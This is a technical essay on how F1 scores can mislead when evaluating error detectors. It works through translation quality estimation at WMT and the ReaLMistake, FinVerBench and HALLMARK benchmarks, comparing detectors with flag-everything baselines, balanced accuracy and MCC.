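The teams in this comparison had tuned their systems for F1 on BAD. Logacheva and colleagues noted that this could make other scores look worse than they were, so they used only artificial data in their second test. They took stretches of text that real systems had mislabeled, mixed them with correctly labeled text until a chosen share of labels was wrong, and repeated this many times. They then asked how many samples each score needed to distinguish a set with, say, 30% wrong labels from one with 30.2%.

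F1-multiplied and MCC tied for first place. Both needed 100 samples to detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points, while F1 on BAD and phrase-level F1-multiplied needed 200, and phrase-level F1 on BAD and sequence correlation needed 500. To detect a difference of 0.04 points, F1-multiplied and MCC needed 2,000 samples and F1 on BAD needed 5,000. MCC's strong result surprised Logacheva and colleagues because it had done poorly in the first test.

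This result is weaker evidence for F1-multiplied than the first test, where no real system ranked below all-BAD or the pessimistic labeling. Each artificial set contains a fixed share of wrong labels, so plain accuracy would also tell the sets apart almost perfectly, even though it gives all-OK a score of 81% on the 2015 data. The test measures how sensitive a metric is to the number of mistakes, but the dispute over F1 was about which kind of mistake should count.

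### The switch in 2016

The organizers made F1-multiplied the official score in 2016. That year's test set had 34,531 German words, of which 19.3% were BAD, so all-BAD had an F1 of 0.323 on BAD and an F1-multiplied score of 0. The best system, from the company Unbabel, had an F1 of 0.560 on BAD. Specia and colleagues reported that every submission beat all-BAD even on the old score, F1 on BAD, although their table includes one at 0.307. The error rate was almost the same as in 2015, when all-BAD beat four systems. All-BAD ranked lower in 2016 mainly because the other systems had improved, possibly helped by more consistent and repetitive data.

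The new score changed the rankings more in a companion task, where systems labeled whole phrases and 29.5% of the phrases were BAD. A University of Alicante system ranked third of ten by F1 on BAD, at 0.493, but ninth by F1-multiplied. Its two F1 scores imply that it flagged about 67% of the phrases. Labeling every phrase BAD scored 0.457 on the old measure, higher than three of the systems, including the organizers' baseline.

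### From F1-multiplied to MCC and back to F1

F1-multiplied was still the main score three years later. Fonseca, Yankovskaya and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, added MCC as a second score because OK labels were so much more common than BAD ones. By then all the translations came from neural networks, and under 14% of the source words used for the ranking were BAD. Flagging every source word would have given an F1 of about 0.24 for the BAD label. By 2023, MCC was the primary score for the word-level task and F1 was a secondary one, according to the rules on CodaLab's *QE shared task 2023 Task 1* (2023), the site where teams submitted their labels.

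Meanwhile the organizers were moving from labeling every word to marking error spans, the stretches of text that contain a mistake, and F1 returned as the main score for span marking. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues ranked systems by an F1 computed over characters, with half credit for finding an error but misjudging its severity.

Flagging too much can still raise a score in this format, depending on how the scoring rule matches spans. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) took the error spans that four language models had marked and lengthened each one on both sides. The F-score went up under a rule that counts any overlap with a real error as a match, even though the marks had become less precise.

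Perrella and colleagues also found that a system could raise its score by flagging too few errors. Between 19% and 77% of the translations in their test sets contained no marked errors, and a system that marks nothing in such a translation gets a perfect score for it. Deleting a system's marks at random therefore raised its score when they averaged F-scores over translations. One 2025 entry, AutoLQA41, ranked first of 13 systems on every version of the F-score averaged this way. It ranked last, with a recall of 6%, on the measure they recommend, which pools the errors from all translations.

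Their measure pairs each marked span with at most one real error and gives credit for the share of characters that overlap, so marking a whole translation as one long error earns little credit. WMT (2026) adopted the measure for its latest error-span task, with extra weight for major errors.

The same edition has a new task that is closer to the original yes-or-no question. A system reads a translated passage and decides whether it is free of errors and could be published without further checking. WMT (2026) chose MCC as the primary score because one label is likely to be much more common than the other. One baseline, Always-Negative, labels every passage as containing errors.

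Using MCC still requires choosing a threshold. The human annotation method was new in 2026, so teams couldn't be sure that a threshold tuned on older data would still be best. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes one of the entries, looked for prompts whose MCC changed little when the threshold moved, rather than picking those with the highest MCC on earlier data.

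## ReaLMistake: what happens when the baseline is too weak

The WMT organizers could see that F1 had misled them because they had also scored a system that labels every word BAD. Kamoi and colleagues used a weaker baseline for ReaLMistake, their 2024 benchmark of errors in language models' responses. Their baseline flags responses at random, at the same rate as errors occur. They tested twelve models as detectors on six sets of responses, and 61 of the 72 F1 scores were below this baseline. Flagging every response would have scored higher than 71 of the 72.

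### The benchmark

ReaLMistake has 900 responses, 420 by GPT-4 and 480 by Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B. They are divided equally among three tasks. In the first, the model writes a math word problem and its solution, following requirements such as "the solution should involve a linear equation". In the second, it checks whether a set of evidence supports every part of a claim from Wikipedia. In the third, it answers a factual question, or classifies the question as unanswerable if it contains a false detail or requires knowledge from after a given date.

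Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labeling the responses, and a second annotator verified each label. The standard was strict. In the fact verification task, for example, a response that skipped part of the claim counted as wrong even if its final verdict was correct.

Kamoi and colleagues gave each detector the original instructions and the response, and the detector output its reasoning followed by a verdict on whether the response contained an error. They used four prompts, which differed in wording and in the order of the possible verdicts, and reported the average score.

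### Two baselines

The random baseline's F1 is about p, the base rate of errors. The table compares this score with the F1 of flagging everything, calculated as 2p/(1 + p) from the published error rates.

| Responses by | Task | Wrong | Random baseline | Flag everything | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Math problems | 87 of 140 | 0.621 | 0.767 | 0.709 (GPT-4-0125) |
| GPT-4 | Fact verification | 88 of 140 | 0.629 | 0.772 | 0.699 (Llama 2 70B) |
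| GPT-4 | Answerability | 87 of 140 | 0.621 | 0.767 | 0.698 (Llama 2 13B and 70B) |
| Llama 2 | Math problems | 128 of 160 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.908 (GPT-4-0125) |
| Llama 2 | Fact verification | 129 of 160 | 0.806 | 0.893 | 0.818 (Llama 2 70B) |
| Llama 2 | Answerability | 130 of 160 | 0.812 | 0.897 | 0.774 (Llama 2 13B) |

Eleven of the 72 scores are above the random baseline, but only one is above the score for flagging everything. GPT-4-0125, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, scored 0.908 on Llama 2's math problems, where flagging everything scores 0.889.

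The older GPT-4-0613 had an F1 of 0.887, just below the score for flagging everything. It caught 81% of the errors, and its precision implies that it flagged only about 8% of the correct responses. At that false positive rate, it needed a recall of 0.815 to match flagging everything, and it had 0.812. GPT-4-0125 caught 87% of the errors but flagged about 18% of the correct responses. The older version has slightly higher balanced accuracy, at about 0.87 against 0.85. But this set had only 32 correct responses, so the difference in false alarms is about three responses, too few to say which detector is better.

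The random baseline also makes some detectors look better than they are. On GPT-4's responses to the answerability task, Llama 2 13B had an F1 of 0.698, above the baseline's 0.621. But its recall was 0.81 and its false positive rate was also about 0.81, so it flagged roughly four responses in five whether or not they were wrong. Random flagging at that rate would have an F1 of 0.70. The detector beat the baseline only by flagging more responses. A random baseline has to flag as often as the detector does to show whether the detector can tell right from wrong.

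### The most precise detector came last

GPT-4-0613 had the opposite problem when it checked GPT-4's fact verification. Its precision was 100% and its recall was 6.8%, so on average it flagged about 6 of the 88 wrong responses and none of the 52 right ones. Its F1 was 0.127, the lowest of the twelve detectors. GPT-4-0125 had the second-lowest F1, 0.208, with a precision of 95%.

Llama 2 70B had the highest F1 on this set, 0.699, and the two most precise detectors had the lowest. Llama 2 70B caught 83% of the errors, but its precision was 62.4%, slightly below the 62.9% that random flagging would get, so it had no apparent ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

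There is about a 6% chance that six responses picked at random from this set would all be wrong, so a single run like GPT-4-0613's could be luck. But an average precision of 100% over four prompts means that none of them produced a false alarm. This is stronger evidence, though not four times as strong, since the prompts may have flagged the same responses. A detector this cautious misses most errors, but its few flags still help a user decide which responses to reject, which a detector that flags everything can't do.

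Many of the other detectors also did better than flagging at random. In 50 of the 72 results, precision was higher than the base rate, so the flagged responses were wrong more often than the rest of the set. Some of those margins are tiny, but others are large. Claude 3 Opus had a precision of 95% on GPT-4's math problems, where 62% of responses were wrong. Its F1 was only 0.501 because it found about a third of the errors.

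### Did strong models miss most errors?

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that top models detect errors at very low recall and do much worse than human experts, which doesn't depend on F1. They also took the many F1 scores below the random baseline as a sign that the task is difficult even for strong models. This argument is weak, because a detector that is nearly always right when it flags an answer can still fall below that baseline if it flags too few.

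On GPT-4's responses, the three strongest detectors (Claude 3 Opus and the two versions of GPT-4) caught fewer than half of the errors in eight of nine results. The exception was GPT-4-0125 on math problems, which caught 59.5%. On the other two tasks, the detectors' recall ranged from 6.8% to 38.6%. Human experts, tested on 35 responses from each set, caught between 82% and 95% of GPT-4's errors with a precision of at least 95%, so most of the errors were detectable. The evidence that the three detectors miss most errors is weaker for Llama 2's responses, where they caught more than half in five of nine results.

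Low recall could mean that a model can't detect the errors, or that it has a high threshold for calling a response wrong. Comparing the four prompts gives some evidence about which. Listing the "error" verdict first raised recall by an average of 16% with one wording and 27% with the other, and asking a model to "detect errors" rather than judge whether the response was valid raised it by 17%. These averages cover all twelve models, though, and Kamoi and colleagues report that the changes had very little effect on the strong ones.

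More capable models also tended to be more cautious detectors. Kamoi and colleagues compared the detectors' performance with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. For GPT-4's responses, precision rose with the rating on all three tasks (correlations of 0.64 to 0.77). Recall fell as the rating rose on fact verification and answerability (−0.66 and −0.67) and barely changed on math. On the two tasks where recall fell, Llama 2 models had the highest F1.

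A smaller test shows how F1 treats the two kinds of detector. Kamoi and colleagues ran three models with a single prompt on 50 of GPT-4's math responses, and the published scores imply these counts:

| | Wrong responses flagged (of 29) | Right responses flagged (of 21) | Labeled correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | 12 | 37 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-0125 | 19 | 3 | 37 | 0.75 |
| Flag everything | 29 | 21 | 29 | 0.73 |

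GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4-0125 labeled the same number of responses correctly, but GPT-3.5 Turbo has the higher F1 despite raising four times as many false alarms. It may be the right choice if missing an error is much worse than a false alarm, but somebody who has to check every flag might prefer GPT-4-0125.

Both models beat flagging everything here, and so did a third, Mixtral 8x7B, on fact verification, with 0.82 against 0.77. The count of one in 72 therefore partly results from averaging over four prompts, some of which a developer would have dropped. However, fifty responses is a small sample, and when Kamoi and colleagues gave Mixtral five attempts at each response and combined them, its score fell to 0.75, below the baseline again.

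### Base rate or better detection?

When detecting errors on math problems, GPT-4-0125 had an F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4's responses and 0.908 for Llama 2's. Llama 2 made more errors, which raises F1 by itself, so we need to know how much of the 20-point gain reflects better detection.

The false positive rate isn't in the published tables, but it follows from the numbers that are. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

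f = rp(1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − p)).

For GPT-4's responses, recall was 0.595, precision was 0.889 and the base rate was 0.621, so f was about 0.12. (The published accuracy of 70.0% gives 0.13 instead, because each published figure is an average over four prompts.) For Llama 2's responses, recall was 0.869 and f was about 0.18.

With both pairs of rates, we can calculate F1 at either error rate. The table shows the results for GPT-4-0125 and for Llama 2 70B on fact verification, whose F1 rose from 0.699 to 0.818.

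| Detector and task | Rates measured on | r | f | F1 at GPT-4's error rate | F1 at Llama 2's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125, math | GPT-4's responses | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4-0125, math | Llama 2's responses | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 70B, facts | GPT-4's responses | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B, facts | Llama 2's responses | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

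If GPT-4-0125 had kept the rates it had on GPT-4's responses, the higher error rate would have raised its F1 only to about 0.73. The other 17 or 18 points come from a change in its behavior, mainly the higher recall. Changing the detector's rates first in the calculation attributes about 3 points to the higher error rate instead of 2, so the order makes little difference.

For Llama 2 70B, by contrast, recall was the same on both sets, and the base rate accounts for 9 or 10 of the 11 points that the calculation gives. Flagging everything gains 12 points on both tasks. The closer a detector is to flagging everything, the more its F1 rises with the error rate, because it raises more false alarms and these become less frequent when fewer answers are correct.

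It isn't clear why GPT-4-0125 found so many more of Llama 2's errors, but they were probably easier to see. About 64% of Llama 2's wrong math responses contained faulty reasoning, compared with 40% of GPT-4's. The rest broke only the instructions, for example by leaving out a required phrase. GPT-4-0125 may be worse at spotting the kind of mistakes GPT-4 makes, but that wouldn't explain why Claude 3 Opus, from a different company, improved even more, from 36% to 73%.

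### Newer detectors

All twelve detectors are now old models. In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same benchmark, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. They reported F1 and F2 but focused on F2 because it favors recall, which they considered crucial for supervising AI systems. They didn't include a baseline that flags every answer as wrong.

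Averaged over the three tasks for GPT-4's responses, flagging every response as wrong scores about 0.77 on F1 and about 0.89 on F2. The best single models were DeepSeek-R1 on F1, with 0.754, and GPT-4o-mini on F2, with 0.822. Pairs of models that discussed each response did better, reaching 0.800 on F1 and 0.863 on F2. On F2, the score Chen and colleagues chose to focus on, no model or pair did as well on average as flagging every response, though the human experts did better, with 0.920.

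A detector's F1 and F2 together determine its precision and recall, from which we can calculate how many correct and incorrect responses it flagged. On GPT-4's math problems, GPT-4o-mini flagged 129 of the 140 responses, including 44 of the 53 correct ones. Its F1 was 0.787, compared with 0.767 for flagging everything. On Llama 2's math problems, it flagged 157 of the 160 responses and its F1 was 0.898, compared with 0.889 for flagging everything.

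On GPT-4's math problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored well because it could usually tell wrong responses from right ones. It caught 74 of the 87 errors and flagged only 15 of the 53 right responses, for an F1 of 0.841. GPT-4-0125 caught about 52 errors, with about half as many false alarms. On answerability, though, DeepSeek-R1 missed nearly half of the errors.

Reasoning models have also improved on BIG-Bench Mistake, a related benchmark that scores how accurately a model locates the mistake in a chain of reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that they far outperform GPT-4 and come close to the maximum score on some tasks. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a fairly small model, scored between 56.5% and 92.0% depending on the task. The low recall that Kamoi and colleagues measured therefore applies to the models of early 2024.

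Chen and colleagues mainly claim that pairs of models should cooperate when they debate. In earlier methods, the two models defend different verdicts and a judge decides. Chen and colleagues instead told each model to fill in what the other had missed, and F1 rose sharply. For GPT-4o-mini paired with Llama 3.1 70B on GPT-4's math problems, F1 was 0.784 with cooperation and 0.667 with competition. The counts implied by these scores make the gain look less impressive. The cooperating pair flagged 135 of 140 responses, catching all 87 errors but also flagging 48 of the 53 correct responses. The competing pair caught 57 errors and flagged 27 correct responses, which gives it a slightly higher balanced accuracy, 0.57 against 0.55.

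Cooperation did help when both models were stronger. QwQ-32B alone caught 76 of the 87 errors in the same set and falsely flagged 17 correct responses. Working with DeepSeek-R1, it caught 82 with the same number of false alarms, and its F1 rose from 0.844 to 0.882. That gain is about a third of the 12-point gap between the two debates above, but all of it comes from finding more errors.

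## FinVerBench: language models that did flag everything

In *FinVerBench*, Silu Panda's 2026 test of how well detectors find errors in company accounts, seven of the fourteen language models flagged every set of accounts as faulty. All seven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had an F1 of 0.743. A simple rule-based program and the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B had lower F1 scores, although they were clearly better at telling faulty accounts from clean ones.

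### One altered number in a set of accounts

Panda started from the annual reports that 43 large American companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each item consists of a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement. Many of the figures have to agree with each other. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the closing cash on the cash flow statement must match the cash on the balance sheet.

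Panda made each faulty item by raising or lowering one figure, usually by 0.5% to 20%. Each company has one clean set of accounts and up to 46 altered ones, so the full corpus has 1,942 faulty items and 43 clean ones. In 119 of the faulty items, the altered figure is not shown to the detector, and Panda left these out when scoring the models.

Panda tested the models on a smaller set of all 43 clean accounts and 62 faulty ones. He prompted them to act as expert auditors and work through a fixed list of 15 checks, such as whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, flagging only genuine errors and ignoring small rounding differences. For comparison, Panda wrote a conventional program that checks 15 relationships known to hold exactly in the clean accounts, so it never raises a false alarm.

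### The order under F1 and under balanced accuracy

The counts in this table follow from the published percentages, and the last column is calculated from the counts.

| Detector | Faulty accounts flagged (of 62) | Clean accounts flagged (of 43) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 | 0.763 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 | 0.752 | 0.523 |
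| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 | 0.744 | 0.515 |
| Seven models that flagged everything | 62 | 43 | 0.743 | 0.500 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 | 0.711 | 0.517 |
| Rule-based program | 32 | 0 | 0.681 | 0.758 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 | 0.656 | 0.575 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 | 0.608 | 0.645 |

The seven models that flagged every answer are MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and three GPT models (5.2, 5.4 and 5.5). The base rate of errors, p, is 62/105, or 0.59. The F1 score, 2p/(1 + p), is therefore 124/167, or 0.743, which is the score Panda published for each model.

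To beat that score, a detector's recall has to exceed p + (1 − p)f. The rule-based program had no false alarms, so it needed a recall above 0.59, which meant catching at least 37 of the 62 errors. It caught 32. Gemma flagged 21% of the clean accounts, which raised the required recall to 0.68, or 42 errors, and it caught 31. Both fell well short, even though all the accounts the program flagged and 31 of the 40 Gemma flagged were faulty.

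A model with perfect recall can beat flagging everything by passing only a couple of clean accounts. GPT-4.1 passed two and flagged the other 103 items, which put it in third place. DeepSeek R1 also passed two clean accounts but missed one error, so its F1 was only 0.001 above that of the seven models that passed nothing.

The 15 detectors rank very differently by balanced accuracy than by F1. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any detector that flags everything, whatever the error rate. The rule-based program moves from 13th place to second, and Gemma moves from last to third. The seven models that flagged everything drop from joint fifth to joint last. Claude Sonnet 4 is first on both measures because it made no mistakes on this test.

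Plain accuracy would also have helped here, but less. The program ranks second by accuracy, with 71% of items right, and Gemma ranks fourth, with 62%. But Llama 4 Maverick labeled 62 of the 105 items correctly, the same number as the models that flagged everything, so accuracy can't distinguish it from them.

### One baseline at three error rates

Panda released the accounts in several sets with different shares of errors, so the score for flagging everything depends heavily on which set a researcher uses.

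| Test set | Faulty | Clean | F1 of flagging everything | F1 of the rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 1,942 | 43 | 0.989 | 0.691 |
| Test used for the models | 62 | 43 | 0.743 | 0.681 |
| Balanced set | 43 | 43 | 0.667 | about 0.68 |

The last figure assumes that the program's recall would be the same on the balanced set. Because the program never flags a clean account, its F1 is 2r/(1 + r), where r is recall, whatever the error rate. That score changes only slightly with the particular errors in each set, but the F1 for flagging everything falls by almost a third on the balanced set. The program is 30 points behind flagging everything on the full corpus, but would be about a point ahead on the balanced set if it caught at least 22 of the 43 errors. At its recall on the 105 items, it would catch about 22.

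Balancing the classes doesn't solve the problem for the other detectors. If its recall and false positive rate stayed the same, Gemma would have an F1 of about 0.59 on the balanced set, still below the 0.667 from flagging everything. Gemma would score higher than flagging everything only if fewer than about 37% of the accounts were faulty.

Panda warned against relying on accuracy alone, because a model that flagged everything would be 97.8% accurate on the full corpus. It would also have 97.8% precision and an F1 of 0.989, so the same objection applies to those measures. The results table includes F1, but Panda based the main findings on recall and the false positive rate, reasoning that a checker with many false alarms would be impractical. That is also why the models' test has a much larger share of clean accounts than the corpus. Panda declined to treat the table as a ranking of models,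 since it covers only one prompt and one way of displaying the figures.

The false positive rates are uncertain, because there are only 43 clean accounts. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of them, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 8.2%.

### Correct sums over incomplete statements

The models that flagged everything may still have been good at arithmetic. Panda reviewed GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms, and in 39 of them the model had found a real gap between the figures on the page. It mistook the gap for an error in the accounts, when the simplified statements had left out some of the lines that make up the totals.

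For example, GPT-4.1 flagged Cisco's clean accounts because cash, receivables and inventory added up to $18.2 billion, while the reported total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of assets that the statement didn't list, such as prepaid expenses. For Amazon, it subtracted tax from pre-tax income and got $60.9 billion, while the reported net income was $77.7 billion. Panda attributes that difference to unlisted items such as income from companies that Amazon partly owns.

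GPT-4.1 passed only the accounts of UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible lines happen to add up approximately. Its answer on Berkshire noted that the statements were consistent at the level of detail given, a qualification missing from all 41 false alarms. Panda found much the same pattern in the false alarms of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but published a full breakdown only for GPT-4.1.

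A rule-based program can fail in the same way. When Panda increased the number of relationships the program checks from 15 to 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean account. One added rule equated capital expenditure with all cash used for investing, which is wrong for any company that also buys other businesses or securities. The extra rules would make the program useless for telling clean accounts from those with errors, yet raise its F1 on the 105 items from 0.681 to 0.743.

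This explanation suggests that a calculator wouldn't help the models, as Panda points out, because it would only confirm that the visible figures don't add up. The models might do better if they had the missing information. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two much older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the transactions behind each statement. Both models caught every statement with a single inserted error and flagged none of the error-free ones. However, GPT-4 had generated the transactions and inserted the errors, so the mismatches may have been easier to spot than those in real accounts.

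Another option is to let a detector abstain when the evidence is insufficient. In *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts the relevant figures, and fixed rules then accept the financial claim, reject it, or abstain. On answers that could be checked against company filings, 97.0% of the system's decisions were right, compared with 58.0% for a language model acting as judge. The judge tended to reject correct answers on all five benchmarks. However, the system leaves more claims undecided.

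### How much the prompt contributed

Several of the false alarms are correct answers to questions in the prompt's checklist. One question is whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets, and for Cisco they don't. Another is whether current assets plus property and equipment equal total assets, which is untrue of any company with other long-term assets, such as goodwill. A model that followed the checklist literally would have to flag most real companies.

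But the prompt can't be the whole cause, because Claude Sonnet 4 had the same checklist and flagged none of the 43 clean accounts. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean account when Panda replaced the checklist with a general instruction to look for inconsistencies. That result is weaker evidence than it appears because, in the main run, 73 of MiniMax's 108 answers were not in the requested format, and Panda's software inferred the verdict from keywords. Such a rule might count a long discussion of possible errors as a flag, even if the answer concluded that the account was clean. DeepSeek R1's results have the same problem, since 64 of its answers were not in the requested format.

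Panda wrote and released a prompt that keeps the checklist but warns that the statements may omit items. Panda did not run it across the models, so we don't yet know how many of the false alarms it would remove.

Research on code review gives some idea of how much a prompt can affect a model's verdicts. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs in one benchmark when they asked only for a verdict, and 451 when they asked for more than a verdict. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found a much smaller effect. When asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 16.0% of correct programs, up from 10.6%. Some of the rejected programs had real bugs, and after Farrag corrected the labels, the increase was from 3.7% to 5.9%.

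An increase that size is far too small to explain a false positive rate of 100%. But neither study gave the models a list of checks that correct programs would fail, so the FinVerBench checklist could have had a much larger effect.

Some of the same models flag far fewer items when the items are complete. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve models to review chip designs written in code, using 114 pairs, each with a correct design and a faulty one. Each model saw one complete design at a time, with its specification.

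| Model | Clean accounts flagged in FinVerBench | Correct designs flagged in RTLReviewBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3% | 58.8% |

These models therefore don't flag everything on every task. All twelve reviewers beat 0.667, the F1 score for flagging everything when half the set is faulty, though the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, only reached about 0.69. As in FinVerBench, most of their errors were false alarms. Across all the models, Mahmud counted 325 correct designs rejected and 59 faulty ones accepted. Some of the rejections were based on requirements that weren't in the specification.

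Instructing GPT-4.1 to trace the design step by step and give its reasoning before its verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false alarms. In FinVerBench, the prompt already required the reasoning first, so the order of the answer is unlikely to be the main cause of the false alarms there.

GPT-5.4 over-reports errors even without a checklist. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave models short passages in which an annotator had marked three to seven language errors, and asked only whether the text had errors. GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 more errors per passage than the annotator, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 2.9 more. Two Gemini models reported fewer. The most likely explanation for the FinVerBench results is that the models already tended to find errors, and the checklist and missing lines gave them something to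 object to in almost every account.

### The rounding test

A separate problem with Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is that a detector could find some errors by looking for stray decimals, without checking any sums. Panda altered the figures by exact percentages, so raising $532 million by 0.5% gave $534.66 million in a statement where every other figure was a whole number of millions. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's explanations did point to suspicious decimals, but in others the model had compared the right figures, such as net income on two different statements.

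Panda then rounded the altered figures to match the rest of each statement and ran the model again. The model's recall fell from 100% to 79%, or 49 of the 62 errors, and it still raised no false alarms. Its F1 fell to 0.883, well above the score for flagging everything.

Qwen 3 235B, second by F1 in the original results, fell further in the ranking. Its recall dropped from 93.5% to 83.9%, while it flagged as many clean accounts as before. With 52 errors caught and 32 false alarms, its F1 works out to 0.712, below the 0.743 for flagging everything. Panda did not repeat the test with the seven models that had flagged everything, but a detector that flags every item would keep the same F1 when the figures are rounded, because its verdicts do not depend on them.

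Even when rounded, these errors are artificial, and a model may find them more easily than real ones. Mahmud compared the two kinds on 42 of the chip designs, which came with both a bug that a language model had made while writing code and one that a program had inserted. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 inserted ones, so the inserted bugs made their recall look better. Their false positive rate, the share of correct versions they rejected, was about the same in both conditions, at 22% and 21%.

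## Citation checkers: how the error rate decides which one ranks higher

Half the models in FinVerBench flagged everything, which makes them easy to spot. None of the thirteen citation checkers that Kim and colleagues compared in HALLMARK does this, and all of them do better than chance. They are harder to rank because some flag far more readily than others, so which of two checkers has the higher F1 often depends on the share of citations that are faulty.

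HALLMARK has 2,526 entries in BibTeX, a format for storing references. The 1,036 genuine ones mostly describe papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 are faulty in one of fourteen ways. Some name a conference that doesn't exist or list "John Doe" as an author. Others are subtler, such as one that cites "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need".

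One of the thirteen tools only checks whether an entry's DOI, its permanent identifier, leads anywhere. The other twelve are language models that judge each entry from memory. Kim and colleagues also tested models that could search databases and their own rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, but kept these separate from the thirteen.

The table gives results for ten of the tools on the first public split, which has 606 faulty entries and 513 genuine ones, a base rate of 54.2%. The last row is calculated.

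| Tool | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 0.893 | 0.760 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 0.890 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.767 | 0.228 | 0.783 | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 0.766 | 0.442 |
| Mistral Large | 0.716 | 0.250 | 0.742 | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.727 | 0.268 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.614 | 0.146 | 0.707 | 0.476 |
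| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.631 | 0.429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.627 | 0.473 |
| DOI lookup | 0.218 | 0.043 | 0.347 | 0.253 |
| Flag everything | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.703 | 0 |

Flagging every entry as faulty gives a higher F1 than the DOI lookup or either Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses more than half of the faulty entries, but it wrongly flags only one genuine entry in 20. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flags 14 in 20, yet its F1 is 10 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a much higher MCC, at 0.473 against 0.268 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

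### The error rate at which two detectors tie

Suppose detector 1 has the higher recall. As before, F1 = 2r / (1 + r + fw), where w = (1 − p)/p is the number of right items for each wrong one. If the two detectors have the same F1, then

r₁(1 + r₂ + f₂w) = r₂(1 + r₁ + f₁w).

The product r₁r₂ appears on both sides and cancels. Collecting the terms in w gives r₁ − r₂ = w(r₂f₁ − r₁f₂), and since 1/w = p/(1 − p),

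p/(1 − p) = (r₂f₁ − r₁f₂) / (r₁ − r₂).

For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the right-hand side is (0.476 × 0.702 − 0.911 × 0.050) / (0.911 − 0.476), or 0.66, so p is about 40%. At that error rate, both have an F1 of about 0.61. DeepSeek has the higher F1 on any test set with a higher error rate, and Gemini on any with a lower one. HALLMARK's first split has an error rate above this threshold, so DeepSeek ranks higher on it.

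Two detectors have the same F1 at no more than one error rate. As the error rate p approaches 1, false alarms stop affecting F1, which then ranks detectors by recall. As p approaches 0, F1 is roughly 2pr/f, where r is recall and f is the false positive rate, so it ranks detectors by the ratio r/f. If one detector has the higher recall and the other has the higher ratio, their ranking reverses at an error rate in between. Gemini's ratio is 9.5 and DeepSeek's is 1.3, so Gemini ranks higher when errors are rare enough.

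If one detector has both the higher recall and the higher ratio of recall to false-flag rate, the formula gives a negative number, and no error rate makes their F1 scores equal. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flags more genuine entries than Gemini 2.5 Flash (15.4% against 10.0%), but its recall is so much higher that its ratio is also higher (5.9 against 5.0). It therefore has the higher F1 at every error rate.

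*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows the same kind of reversal by plotting the F1 of two classifiers against the share of positives. It warns that researchers could exploit this by choosing a test set with a share of positives that makes their own classifier score higher.

### Two percent errors

*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends recalculating precision and F-scores for the error rate in actual use if the test set can't match it. Kim and colleagues did this for precision, taking 2% as a realistic share of faulty citations at a conference. The next table gives their figures, along with others that were calculated from recall and the false positive rate. The calculated figures are F1 at 2%, the last row, and the 1% figures for Gemini and the DOI lookup.

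| Tool | Precision at 1% errors | Precision at 2% | Precision at 5% | F1 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8% | 16.3% | 33.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 23.6% | 0.19 |
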